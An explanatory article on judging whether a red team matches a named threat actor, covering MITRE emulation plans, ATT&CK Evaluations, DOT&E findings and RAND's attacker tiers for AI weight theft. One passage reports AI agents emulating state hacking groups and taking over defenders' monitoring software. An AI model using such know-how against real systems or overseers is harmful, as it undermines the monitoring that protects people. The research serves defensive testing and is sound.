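# How to Show That a Red Team Matches a Named Threat Actor

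## What it means for a red team to match an attacker

A red team is a group that an organisation authorises to attack it the way a real adversary would. The team usually works towards a set goal, such as reaching a payment system or copying a protected file, and most of the organisation's defenders do not know that the test is under way. Armed forces, banks and technology companies commission red teams to find out whether their defences work. If the team gets in, the result needs little interpretation. If it fails, a customer or regulator still has to decide whether the attacker they worry about, perhaps a foreign intelligence service, would have failed too. That depends on how good a substitute the team was for that attacker.

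A penetration test is narrower than a red team exercise. Authorised testers search for exploitable weaknesses within an agreed scope, usually with less time and less secrecy than a red team has. NIST, the US standards agency, expects more of a red team, which its glossary describes as emulating a potential adversary's "attack or exploitation capabilities".

The adversary may be a single threat actor, meaning a person or group that carries out attacks, or a whole class of them. Analysts track clusters of activity under labels such as APT29, and a labelled cluster is a named threat actor. MITRE's *Adversary Emulation Library* (2020), a public collection of test plans from a US non-profit research organisation, describes APT29 as a well-resourced group whose aims appear to align with Russia's interests. The label covers only the activity that analysts have seen and grouped together, and the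 people behind it may be capable of much more. An adversary class is broader and groups attackers by capability, such as organised criminals or leading state agencies. RAND, a US research institute, ranks attack operations in five tiers of capability.

Adversary emulation is testing that reproduces the recorded behaviour of a particular threat actor. The claim that a red team matches a stated attacker is stronger. It means the team's resources, knowledge and persistence are at least comparable to the attacker's.

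### Why a failed attack proves less than a successful one

A break-in proves that a system is weak, whoever achieved it. If two students with free software can reach the payment system, a state agency can too, and the finding is more serious because the students are so much less capable. A failed attempt is evidence mostly about attackers weaker than the team. If a very strong team fails, petty criminals would probably fail too, but a failure by the two students is little evidence that a state agency would fail.

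In the early 1970s, two US Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, attacked Multics, an operating system that many people could use at once and one of the most secure of its day. In their 1974 report, they warned that a team of experts "can only show the existence of vulnerabilities but cannot prove their non-existence". When they reprinted the report in *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002), they added that finding nothing indicates only that the team failed to find anything.

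Later writers have made the argument more general. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argued that no observation allows anyone to declare an arbitrary system secure. *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, likewise treats "this system is secure" as a universal claim that no amount of evidence can confirm. Herley added that nobody can refute the claim that some further measure is necessary for security. A critic of a red team can therefore always object that it should have had another month or a better tool, and no test result will answer the objection. Naming the attacker limits such objections because it replaces the claim that nobody can break in with the claim that a group with roughly the named attacker's means would fail, which a test can at least provide evidence about.

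An example with invented numbers shows how much the quality of the team matters, though it isn't a way of scoring real tests. Suppose that 50 of 100 systems are weak, meaning that the named attacker could break into them. A team that would break into 80% of weak systems gets into 40 of them and fails against the other 10 and all 50 sound ones. Since 10 of its 60 failures involve weak systems, a buyer who hears that this team failed should lower the chance that the system is weak from 50% to about 17%. A team that would break into only 20% of weak systems gets into 10 and fails against 90, of which 40 are weak. Its failure lowers the chance of weakness only to about 44%, so the buyer learns almost nothing from the test.

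In general, if *p* is the chance of weakness before the test and *d* is the share of weak systems that the team would break, the chance after a failure is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). The starting point matters as well as the team:

| Chance of weakness before the test | After a failure by the 80% team | After a failure by the 20% team |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 8% |
| 50% | 17% | 44% |
| 90% | 64% | 88% |

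A success by either team would put the chance at 100% in every row. Nobody knows *d* for a real team, and claiming a match in effect means claiming that *d* is high for the attacker in question. Repeating the test does not solve this problem. If the team failed because it lacked some tool or skill, it will probably fail again for the same reason, so the second failure adds little evidence.

A team also has no single value of *d*, since it may be excellent at finding one kind of weakness and nearly hopeless at another. Karger and Schell's example was the trap door, a hidden way into a system that opens only to someone with a secret key. They regarded authorised hacking as useless for detecting one, since the testers do not have the key. They had also tried one out by planting a harmless trap door in the Multics development system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Honeywell,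 the manufacturer, unwittingly shipped it to the Pentagon. Their 1974 report hinted at the trap door, but about another year passed before anyone found it, during an intensive security audit at General Motors. If an ordinary test team had reported finding no weaknesses, that would have been almost no evidence that the system could resist an attacker who held the key.

### What has to be comparable

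The office of the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) pays for red teams to attack US military networks during exercises. Its *Cyber Assessment Program* report for fiscal year 2021 compared what intelligence agencies knew of advanced attackers with what the military's red teams could imitate. The most frequent gaps were too little time on the network, limited toolsets, deficient tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs, the attacker's aims, general methods and specific ways of carrying them out), unrealistic rules of engagement, and no end-to-end plan for a coherent campaign. DOT&E also asked for more red-team resources in the same report, so it had some reason to stress the shortfall. But an office that sponsors tests has little to gain from calling them unrepresentative, and the list is specific enough to be useful.

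Most of what a red team must match falls under three headings. One is resources, meaning what the attacker can use: money, staff, computing infrastructure, specialised tools, and perhaps zero-days, which are software vulnerabilities that the vendor does not yet know about or has not fixed. Resources also include equipment for rehearsal, so a team that has to practise on the live target has fewer resources than an attacker who owns a copy. Karger and Schell tried out their programs on a duplicate Multics machine before they approached the one at MIT, so the defenders there had far fewer mistakes to notice.

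Knowledge includes both general skill and familiarity with the particular target: how the system works, who runs it and which suppliers it depends on. How much of this knowledge a team may fairly have is open to dispute. After the Multics test, a rumor spread that the two officers had broken in only because they had special access. Both had worked on Multics as students at MIT. They replied that they had left months before anyone considered the test, that they had used no privileged accounts on the two systems they were attacking, and that any user at the MIT site could read the source code. MIT routinely sold time on the machine, so a foreign agency could in principle have bought time and read the same code. This is the right kind of answer because it addresses whether the stated attacker could have learned the same things, which matters more than how the team learned them.

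Persistence means having the time and the will to wait, stay hidden, and come back by another route after a setback. DOT&E contrasted exercises of one to two weeks with long-duration operations, in which a team can scout more quietly and find ways in that would otherwise go undetected. It funded such operations at six military commands in fiscal 2021 but acknowledged that a shortage of planners and operators made them more "part-time" than persistent. DOT&E cited the SolarWinds intrusion, in which the attackers kept their access for months, as the sort of attack the department had to prepare for.

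These quantities can partly substitute for one another. For example, an organisation may give its testers information that an attacker would have needed months to gather. Having less time than the attacker then matters less than it seems to, provided that someone can justify the estimate of how much time the information saves.

Even a perfectly matched team will give a misleading result if the test excludes targets or methods the attacker would use. In 2021 the Pentagon's agreements with cloud vendors did not let it independently test vendor-owned infrastructure, although it was storing classified data there. Commanders also restrict attacks that would disrupt an exercise. According to DOT&E, they seldom let troops experience representative effects, which gave troops and leaders "a false sense of confidence." DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes some improvement, with commands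 allowing controlled, low-impact effects but remaining cautious about anything riskier.

The defenders also have to work as they would on an ordinary day. NIST's definition of *Red Team Blue Team Approach* has them defending over a significant period and in a representative operational context, which is hard to reconcile with a week's notice and extra staff on shift. In its findings for fiscal 2025, DOT&E found that Navy ships reported more cyber incidents when red teams attacked them, and it credited an embedded defence team and the prepared responses that the team circulates before each assessment. This is evidence that preparation helps, but it is weaker evidence of how a crew would respond to a real attack without such a reminder.

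### Behaving like an attacker and being as capable as one

NIST defines a red team in terms of an adversary's capabilities. Much of what the industry calls adversary emulation concerns behaviour instead, and a team can match one far better than the other. The stated aim of MITRE's *Adversary Emulation Plans* is for testers to "behave generally like a specific adversary", keeping to its known TTPs with some freedom in how they carry them out. The plans draw on ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attacker methods, and on published threat reports. MITRE acknowledges that few of those reports cover how attackers chain techniques together or how they work at the keyboard, and that its plans share this limitation. It filled the gap with a sample sequence based on general red-teaming experience, so in those areas testers are imitating other testers rather than the named adversary.

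The MITRE library holds plans for APT29 and for FIN6, a criminal group that steals and sells payment card data. One team could run the FIN6 plan one week and the APT29 plan the next with the same people and budget. The team would behave differently without becoming more capable. A leading state group is dangerous partly because, when its usual method fails, it may write a new tool, use a zero-day it has been saving, or wait half a year. A plan compiled from past intrusions contains only the methods that the group needed on those occasions and that somebody caught and published.

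Emulation is still useful. MITRE presents it as a safe and repeatable way to test, among other things, how well an organisation detects or prevents a given actor's actions, and for that purpose what matters is how faithfully the team copies the actor's behaviour. A defender who misses APT29's documented methods has a problem whoever uses them. But when a supplier writes "we withstood an APT29 emulation", a customer may wrongly take it to mean "APT29 could not get in". A different team might match a state agency's skill and resources while working nothing like any group on record. If that team failed to get in, its failure would be better evidence than a failed emulation that such an agency could be kept out, but poorer evidence that the defenders would recognise a particular group's habits.

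### From tiger teams to standing programmes

The practice began with time-sharing computers, which held many users' programs and data in one machine at once. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, trace the US military's concern about this to the 1960s, when RAND carried out some early penetration studies for the government. A Pentagon task force under RAND's Willis Ware noted in 1970 that operating systems were already too large and complex to test exhaustively. Two years later a panel led by the consultant James Anderson told the Air Force that "tiger teams", the term then used for expert groups of authorised attackers, had succeeded whenever they tried to get round the security controls of existing systems. One such test ran from July 1971 to August 1972 against a Defense Intelligence Agency system. According to the history on Multicians, a website about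 Multics, the testers ended up controlling the machine from a distant terminal.

With that record, nobody had much reason to ask whether the testers matched a Soviet intelligence service. Their job was to prove weakness, and any competent team could do it. This was the purpose of the Multics test. Honeywell had at first declined to work on improvements because it thought the system secure enough, and the Air Force wanted evidence that it wasn't. Karger and Schell's conclusion still depended on the attacker. They judged Multics acceptable in a benign setting where every user held a Secret or Top Secret clearance, but unfit for one open to users without clearances. In an early case of a vendor presenting a list of repaired holes as a guarantee, Honeywell then issued a press release stating that the Air Force had found some problems, that they were all fixed, and that the Air Force now "certified"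 Multics security. Karger and Schell called this inaccurate.

In fiscal 2003 Congress set up the programme under which DOT&E assesses military networks during major exercises. Financial regulators have since begun supervising red-team tests of banks, and MITRE opened its library of emulation plans in 2020. By fiscal 2025 the DOT&E programme was supporting more than 70 assessment events a year, including six long-duration campaigns.

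As defences improved, red teams began to fail more often, and whether they matched real attackers became a practical question. DOT&E reported for fiscal 2018 that its red teams were having more difficulty, partly because network defences were better and partly because the teams had too little time to prepare the attacks a real adversary would use. A year later, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* (2019) described a "widening gap" between its red teams and nation-state attackers. For fiscal 2022, DOT&E argued that it needed test capabilities comparable to those of Russia and China to judge whether the department could withstand them. In its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E again observed that red teams are finding it harder to gain and keep access and that they need better resources. DOT&E does not estimate how much of the difficulty comes from stronger defences and how much from under-equipped red teams.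 The detailed results are classified and go to the owners of the networks.

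## Turning a named group's known behaviour into a test

A team that claims to have tested a system against a named group can usually produce an emulation plan and a log of what its operators did. The plan is mostly other people's work. Incident responders wrote up real intrusions, analysts attributed them to a group, and somebody translated the accounts into standard techniques, put the techniques in order and worked out how a tester could carry them out. An outsider can check much of this, because most of it is public. But these steps lose some information, so the people who write and run the plan have to fill the gaps with their own judgement.

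### From incident reports to a plan

Turla, a Russian espionage group, is a convenient example because MITRE has published an ATT&CK entry, an emulation plan and product-test results for it. A security firm first investigates a break-in and publishes a report on what the intruders did. If the tools, methods and infrastructure resemble those in earlier cases, the firm's analysts may attribute the break-in to a group they already track. Contributors to ATT&CK then add the reported behaviour to the group's entry. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) says an entry contains an identifier, a name, known aliases, and the techniques and software that reports link to the group. (IOCs, or indicators of compromise, are traces such as file hashes and internet addresses.) MITRE revised the Turla entry in April 2026, according to a change log from its Center for Threat-Informed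 Defense. The entry attributes the group to Russia's Federal Security Service and mentions victims in more than 50 countries since at least 2004, as well as some of the group's in-house malware.

ATT&CK gives each technique a number, so phishing has the same label everywhere, but anyone translating a report into techniques still has to recognise them in a prose account. *Beyond Single Reports* (2026) describes this manual work as slow and error-prone. Automation is not yet a good substitute, as the best automated approach reached an F1 score of 72.5% on single reports, where 100% would mean that it found every technique and added no wrong ones.

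A plan usually draws on several reports. For FIN6, the card-stealing group, the Center used reports from organisations including Visa and the security firm FireEye, according to *Automatic Mapping of Unstructured Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2022). MITRE's *ATT&CK Evaluations Library Overview*, which uses Turla as its example, describes the layout of a finished plan. The plan opens with a summary of whom the group targets, how and, where possible, why, with citations to public reports. An operational flow then outlines one or more scenarios, from the first breach to the group's objective. The rest is step-by-step procedures, with one version for people and another for software such as Caldera, MITRE's automated emulation platform. Operators can run a whole scenario or test single steps.

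Those who write a test plan may have to supply much of it themselves, as MITRE's team did in its earlier plan for APT3. APT stands for advanced persistent threat, a capable attacker that stays in a network for a long time. The team read about what APT3's tools could do, then compiled other ways to produce the same behaviour, including equivalents in popular red-team tools. The plan's field manual therefore mixes the group's reported actions with substitutes. MITRE calls these plans prototypes that share the limits of public reports, and it gives operators some latitude. A team can therefore follow the APT3 plan correctly while using few of the commands that APT3 used.

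*The Procedural Semantics Gap in ATT&CK-in-STIX* (Ferraz, Sonaglio and colleagues, 2025) measured what is missing from ATT&CK's machine-readable data, which MITRE distributes in a standard format called STIX. The researchers examined the entries for groups and for campaigns, meaning individual operations. Only 43% of ATT&CK's techniques appeared in any campaign. The group entries covered more techniques, but neither kind of entry gave the order of the steps, which steps depended on others, or what conditions each one needed. For one campaign, the data included a technique and the kind of service the attackers had abused, but not how to tell whether the step had worked. Analysts had to supply such details before the researchers could build a working test.

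The researchers also looked for a common sequence across campaigns and found little more overlap than random data would produce. This result is weaker than it looks because the data don't record the actual order of techniques, so the researchers arranged them by the usual stages of an attack. The study also covers only the structured data, whereas people writing a test plan can go back to the original reports, which sometimes contain the missing details. Even so, two competent teams could start from the same group entry, write quite different tests, and both truthfully cite the entry as their source.

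### Checking the log

The operators' techniques are the easiest thing to check. An assessor can compare the log with the group's ATT&CK entry and calculate precision, the share of techniques in the log that also appear in the entry, and recall, the share of techniques in the entry that the operators used. Both matter, because a team that uses only three techniques, all listed in the entry, has 100% precision but has tested very little of the group's known behaviour.

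Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, measured precision for AI agents. They gave one model, Claude Opus 4.6, instructions drawn from the ATT&CK entries of five state groups and set it against AI defenders on two practice networks. One network imitated a technology company and the other came from a military-intelligence exercise. The agents played each group against two different defenders on each network, which made 20 experiments. On the company network, most of the techniques that the agents used did appear in the profile of the group they were imitating:

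| Group imitated | Techniques observed | Number in the group's ATT&CK profile | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| APT44 (Sandworm) | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus Group | 38 | 21 | 55% |

Balassone and colleagues conclude that an observer could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups. The percentages alone can't establish that, because some techniques are so common that almost any intrusion would produce matches. In the version of ATT&CK that Saha and colleagues studied, 79 of 152 groups relied on getting someone to open a malicious file. None of the agents got in through targeted phishing, and none used custom malware, encrypted control channels or anti-forensic methods, even though ATT&CK records several of the five groups taking such precautions.

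On the military network, the defences stopped the agents early, and the researchers put the agents' coverage of the relevant profile at only 4 to 8%. A failed attack like this is less reassuring than it may seem, because a team stopped early never performs most of the behaviour it planned to reproduce, and its log contains little evidence that it resembled the group.

A matching technique number does not show that the operators worked the way the group does. For example, a mass-mailed attachment and a message written for one engineer are both phishing. The *Methodology Overview* from MITRE Engenuity, MITRE's technology foundation, explains that the foundation's testers carry out the same technique by different methods because real attackers do. To check procedures, an assessor needs a log of what the operators did at each step and a plan that cites a report for that step. The assessor can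 check the sequence by comparing the times in the log with the operational flow. But where MITRE took the order from general red-teaming experience, a perfect match shows only that the team followed the plan.

Operators sometimes depart from the plan, and a useful log records where and why. In eight of the ten experiments on the company network, the agents took over the defenders' monitoring software and used it to control other machines, which was not in any of the five profiles. A human team might do the same given the same opening. Improvising may make the test harder, and a real attacker would improvise too, but from that point on the log is evidence of the operators' skill rather than the group's habits.

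### What ATT&CK Evaluations measure

The best-known use of emulation plans is ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE's tests of commercial security products. Vendors volunteer their products, and MITRE builds a test network and attacks it. Trifiletti describes the preparation in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*. Intelligence staff choose a group and break down its methods using reports and malware samples, developers write tools that reproduce the behaviour, and detection engineers work out what a product should detect. MITRE publishes the results without ranking the products.

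MITRE words its announcements carefully. In 2023 MITRE Engenuity released results for 30 products tested against behaviour "informed by" Turla. For the December 2025 round, MITRE (2025) described one scenario as "inspired by" Scattered Spider, a criminal group that relies heavily on deceiving people. The other featured Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group. This round was the first to include attacks in cloud systems, and it put more weight than before on whether products blocked attacks as well as detecting them.

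A round covers only some of a group's methods. In 2024, MITRE emulated 14 techniques from hackers linked to North Korea, 16 from the ransomware group CL0P and 31 from another, LockBit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). For comparison, ATT&CK's entry for Lazarus Group, one of the North Korean groups, listed 92 techniques in 2024, counting sub-techniques.

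The results show how each product responded to each step. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) criticised the early rounds because MITRE reported single steps without analysing the attack as a whole, and did little to interpret the results. A product could flag most of the steps and still miss the ones that would have let a defender stop the attack in time. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, told Infosecurity Magazine that the results should not be used as a benchmark from one year to the next, because each round emulates different adversaries. He said their purpose is to compare how well products detect a particular threat actor.

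The conditions also differ from those of an attack on a customer. In Dark Reading's *MITRE's Latest ATT&CK Simulations Tackle Cloud Defenses*, the programme's technical lead, Lex Crumpton, called the work "purple-teaming", in which attackers and defenders cooperate. Vendors know that a test is coming and get a document that sets out its scope, but they don't know which techniques MITRE will choose from it. Clancy regards the chance to improve products beforehand as a benefit, and it probably is one for the industry as a whole. But the same product may do worse with a customer's overworked staff running it on a night when nobody expects an attack.

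Marketing tends to drop these qualifications. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) noted that several of the eleven participants in the 2025 round boasted of 100% detection. *MITRE ATT&CK Evals*, a commentary from the research firm Forrester, argues that products should at minimum be able to detect an attack modelled on a well-known group. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at the security vendor CrowdStrike, called the tests "vendor theater", though he still saw value in testing against known TTPs.

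The programme has also lost participants. Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, counted 30 vendors in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the 2025 round, saying they wanted to concentrate on their products. Clancy conceded that MITRE may have made the test too hard. Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, Sophos and others have since joined PIVOT, a rival programme from the British firm SE Labs. SE Labs' testers also impersonate known groups, but they follow each attack through to see where protection failed and what happened next. The firm expects to publish the first results in January 2027.

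### What the public record leaves out

*Attackers reveal their arsenal* (2024), a study of the techniques in ATT&CK, warns that the data include only what experts detected and reported. The data therefore probably underrepresent the methods that defenders fail to notice, which are the most important ones to test.

Saha and colleagues tried to find out how much ATT&CK's group entries leave out. The April 2024 version listed 152 groups and 839 techniques and sub-techniques. For 388 of these 839, it named no group that used them, although presumably somebody had seen attackers do so. The researchers then searched 920 of the reports that ATT&CK cites for technique numbers, and found them in only 122 reports, on 63 groups. Those 122 reports mentioned 470 different techniques, more than the 451 that ATT&CK attributed to all 152 groups together. This isn't an exact count of omissions, because a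 number in a report does not prove that the group used the technique, and the search missed techniques described only in words. But it does suggest that the group entries omit techniques that their own sources contain.

Coverage is uneven as well. The average group had 23 techniques listed, but a quarter of groups had seven or fewer and four groups had none. A plan for a poorly documented group will be short, and the group may be either unimportant or very good at hiding. The catalogue has grown since then. SCYTHE, which sells emulation software, counted 178 groups and 59 campaigns in version 19.

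The record also lags behind the attackers. Somebody has to discover an intrusion and publish a report, ATT&CK issues a new version only about every six months, and then somebody has to revise the emulation plan. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for version 20, released in October 2026, list new techniques that use AI and a campaign in which attackers used AI to breach Mexican government infrastructure. A plan from 2023 will not include these unless somebody has updated it.

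### Groups with more than one name

Security firms use different names for the same group. *Game of Clones*, Sophos' account of taking part in the 2025 evaluation, uses the firm's own names for the two groups, GOLD HARVEST for Scattered Spider and BRONZE PRESIDENT for Mustang Panda. Microsoft names groups after weather, and CrowdStrike names them after animals that stand for countries. *APT-ClaritySet* (2025) notes that a single group ends up with several names, which makes reports hard to compare.

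A group label stands for a cluster of activity. Each firm sees different intrusions and draws its own cluster boundaries, so the names are not simply synonyms and a conversion table would not solve the problem. *Hesperus is Phosphorus* (2025), an attempt to map the names across firms, found overlapping operations and conflicting labels. It also found firms that had used several names for the same cluster over the years, and labels such as Winnti that cover both attackers and their tools. According to the study, its combined map may not accurately show who the attackers are.

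Where analysts draw a group's boundaries determines what goes into an emulation plan. If they have merged two groups, the plan may combine methods that no single group uses together. If they have split one group in two, each plan will lack some of the group's methods. MITRE keeps separate plans for Carbanak and FIN7, both of which target businesses for money, and warns readers not to confuse them. Analysts also attribute intrusions partly by the methods used, so they might put an intrusion in which Turla behaved unusually under another label or none. Turla's entry would then make the group look more consistent than it is. A supplier's claim to have emulated Turla is therefore clear only if the reader can find out whose definition of Turla the team used, and from what date.

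### From the same techniques to the same threat

If a team reproduces everything on record for a group, in the right order, and fails to get in, the group itself might still have succeeded. Techniques are a poor guide even to who is attacking. Saha and colleagues found that only 52 of the 152 groups in ATT&CK had at least one technique that no other group shared. Some of those techniques probably looked unique only because of gaps in reporting. For example, APT28 was the only group on record for network denial of service, which is a common form of attack.

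The researchers then added data on software, exploited vulnerabilities and further reports, along with the groups in Malpedia, a larger database. Of the resulting 807 groups, 64% still had no unique behaviour. Combinations of techniques may be more distinctive. The average pair of groups in ATT&CK shared only about 7% of the techniques that either used, though the researchers warn that patchy data could explain the low overlap.

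Techniques are even weaker evidence of how capable an attacker is. In the experiments by Balassone and colleagues, one model played all five groups. It compromised the company network as every group, while every attempt on the military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. Changing the profile affected some of the techniques the agents used late in an attack but not the outcome, which the researchers attributed to the layout of the networks. They ran each combination only once, so they could easily have missed smaller effects. Still, if the military network's owner had claimed that it could withstand APT29, APT41 and Lazarus Group, the only evidence would have been six failures by a single model.

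Balassone and colleagues draw a more alarming conclusion, that the barrier to operating like a state group has collapsed. Their evidence supports this only in a narrow sense. The agents could exploit preset passwords in the company network, and they left out much of what makes a state group expensive to run, such as custom malware and serious efforts at stealth.

### What repeatable plans test well

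A defender of emulation can accept all of this, because the strongest argument for emulation is about detection. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) argues that a plan makes red teaming a repeatable measurement rather than a demonstration. Testers write the plan first, carry it out identically on each configuration and score what the defences produce. If an organisation runs the Turla plan, changes its monitoring and runs the plan again, it can reasonably credit any improvement to the new monitoring. A red team that improvises can't support this comparison, because it will use what it learned on the first attempt in the second.

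Groups share many techniques, which makes it hard to infer a particular attacker but helps defenders train. In the data that Saha and colleagues studied, 17 techniques each appeared in the entries of at least a quarter of all groups. A defender who learns to catch these in a Turla exercise is better prepared for dozens of other groups, including some that analysts have not yet named.

How much such a test shows about the defenders depends on whether they know about it. In *Maturing Threat Informed Adversary Emulation with ATT&CK*, Tan (2025), who leads an emulation team, advises beginners to test single techniques first, then combine them into ordered attacks that they run together with the defenders. Mature teams can then run unannounced attacks, without restarts, and measure how long the defenders take to notice and respond. If a team repeats a plan at this stage, defenders who know it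 can tune their alerts to its particular procedures, and a better score may mean only that they have learned the test. Varying the procedures, as MITRE does, reduces this problem but makes runs harder to compare.

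## How AI security frameworks rank attackers

Emulation plans do not estimate how many people or how much money and time a group could commit to its next target, although a defence's success may depend on them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how AI companies could protect their models from theft, ranked attackers by these resources. Model weights are the learned numbers that hold an AI model's abilities, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. Later AI security frameworks use the study's five tiers of attacker and five levels of protection, so these tiers and levels are the obvious standard for judging a claim that a red team matches a class of attacker.

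### The five tiers

RAND calls its tiers operational capacity categories and numbers them OC1 to OC5. It defines each by describing an operation:

| Tier | People | Expertise | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | 1 | Limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target |
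| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 | Experienced security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access (except for insiders) |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | Experience in various professions, including cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications |
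| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 | The same range of professions, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades, plus the state resources of OC4 |

The budget covers only the specific operation and excludes what the attacker spent earlier on tools and infrastructure. That is why OC4 can look cheap, at $100,000 per person for a year's work.

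OC3 also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled employee or a senior member of the research team. Insiders have much less money and skill than the ten professionals, but they can already reach sensitive systems. RAND grouped them together because defending against either takes a similar investment, though only some of the measures are the same. A red team that claims to match OC3 therefore has to emulate both the professionals and the insiders. A red team that claims to match a higher tier also needs an insider's access, since each tier by definition includes the capacities of all those below it.

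Each tier's description sets its upper limit. OC4 covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" 100 people with $10 million, and anything clearly larger falls into OC5. OC5, the top tier, therefore ranges from just above $10 million to $1 billion. A red team with $20 million would exceed OC4's budget limit but have only a fiftieth of the budget of the largest OC5 operation. A customer who buys "OC5 testing" therefore also needs to know the red team's headcount and budget.

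Real teams also tend to match different tiers on different factors. Ten experienced professionals hired for three weeks would have the staff and skill of OC3 but only about as much time as OC2. RAND acknowledges that funding, expertise, staff numbers, existing access and infrastructure all vary between attackers, and that it combined them into one scale for simplicity. It advises readers to choose the tier that fits best and adjust their defences where the attacker they fear differs from it. It gives no rule for how far greater skill makes up for less time, whereas product certifiers score each factor separately.

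### One country, several tiers

The tiers rank operations, so one attacker can appear in more than one tier. RAND puts capable hacker groups in OC2 when they attack at random or give the target low priority, and many world-renowned criminal groups in OC3. It estimates that the most capable states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most.

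Naming a country therefore does not identify a tier. An AI company that claims it could keep out Chinese intelligence may mean a standard operation by 100 people, or a national priority with ten times the staff and a hundred times the money. The operation it would face depends partly on how much the state wants its models, which can change from one year to the next without any change in the state's capabilities.

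Labels such as APT29 have the same ambiguity. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A red team that faithfully emulates a state group's publicly known attacks may therefore reproduce only the group's operations at OC4 or below.

### Where the scale comes from

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six worked on information security in government national security posts, and six worked in the security industry. Four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at leading AI organisations, and two specialised in insider threats. RAND consulted experts when developing the five tiers, and describes the tiers as thresholds along a continuum. It does not explain how it chose particular figures,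 such as the 100 people in OC4.

The researchers then compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories that range from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. They included a vector if they found evidence that attackers had used it successfully. They also included some that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and a few that several experts vouched for despite a lack of public evidence.

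For each vector and each tier, RAND gave a feasibility score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80%. A few of the scores show where the tiers diverge:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (deceiving employees) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding less secure copies of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
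| Bribing an employee or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired by the company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Deliberate backdoors in access-control products or protocols | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Even an amateur has a fair chance of deceiving somebody, but the experts thought that getting an agent hired would probably fail for criminals and was very likely to work for a state that made the target a top priority. RAND counts eight attack vectors that are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A red team of ordinary security professionals may well be unable to use these vectors either, so they are a sensible place to start when checking a claim that the team matches a state.

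Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company that has only widely available defences. If the vector involves beating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the researchers assumed that the company had it. The attacker succeeds by making real progress towards the weights, even if it needs other vectors to complete the theft. The score also reflects whether the weakness is likely to exist and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk of exploiting it. For OC3, the score describes whichever kind of attacker is best at that vector.

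A 5 in the OC5 column therefore describes an attack on an ordinary company. It does not measure how the same operation would fare against a company with state-of-the-art defences, which is usually what the buyer of a red-team test wants to know. Vectors that score 1 can also succeed. A vector that works one time in ten gets that score, but an attacker who could make seven independent attempts would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. RAND warns that the overall chance rises when many operations of the same tier are likely.

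These success rates are expert estimates, not measurements. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The researchers circulated draft scores, held workshops to debate them, and set aside opinions that known attacks directly contradicted. RAND calls the result a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average.

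### Agreement at the bottom, dispute at the top

The experts agreed far more about what OC1 to OC3 could do than about OC4 and OC5. Their views varied relatively little on ordinary digital attacks but widely on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and whether attackers have large numbers of zero-days. These are largely the methods that separate a state from a criminal gang, and the hardest for an outsider to observe. An expert can study dozens of published criminal intrusions, but few people have seen a top-priority state operation, and those who have can seldom discuss it.

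RAND suspects that its assessments are too low, because it expects capable attackers to have methods that outside experts have not yet thought of. It cites cases in which states used a technique years or decades before anyone else discovered it. This makes a match with OC5 especially hard to demonstrate, since showing that a team is comparable to an attacker requires knowing roughly what the attacker can do, and the people best placed to know gave conflicting answers.

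### From tiers to security levels

RAND matches each tier with a security level, from SL1 to SL5, defined as the protection a system needs against operations of that tier. An SL3 system should therefore withstand OC3 operations. The researchers placed the defences against each vector at the level matching the lowest tier at which that vector scored above 1. By this rule, defences against bribery begin at SL3 and those against planted employees at SL4. The researchers then revised the lists with the experts, partly to make sure that some defences would still hold if others failed.

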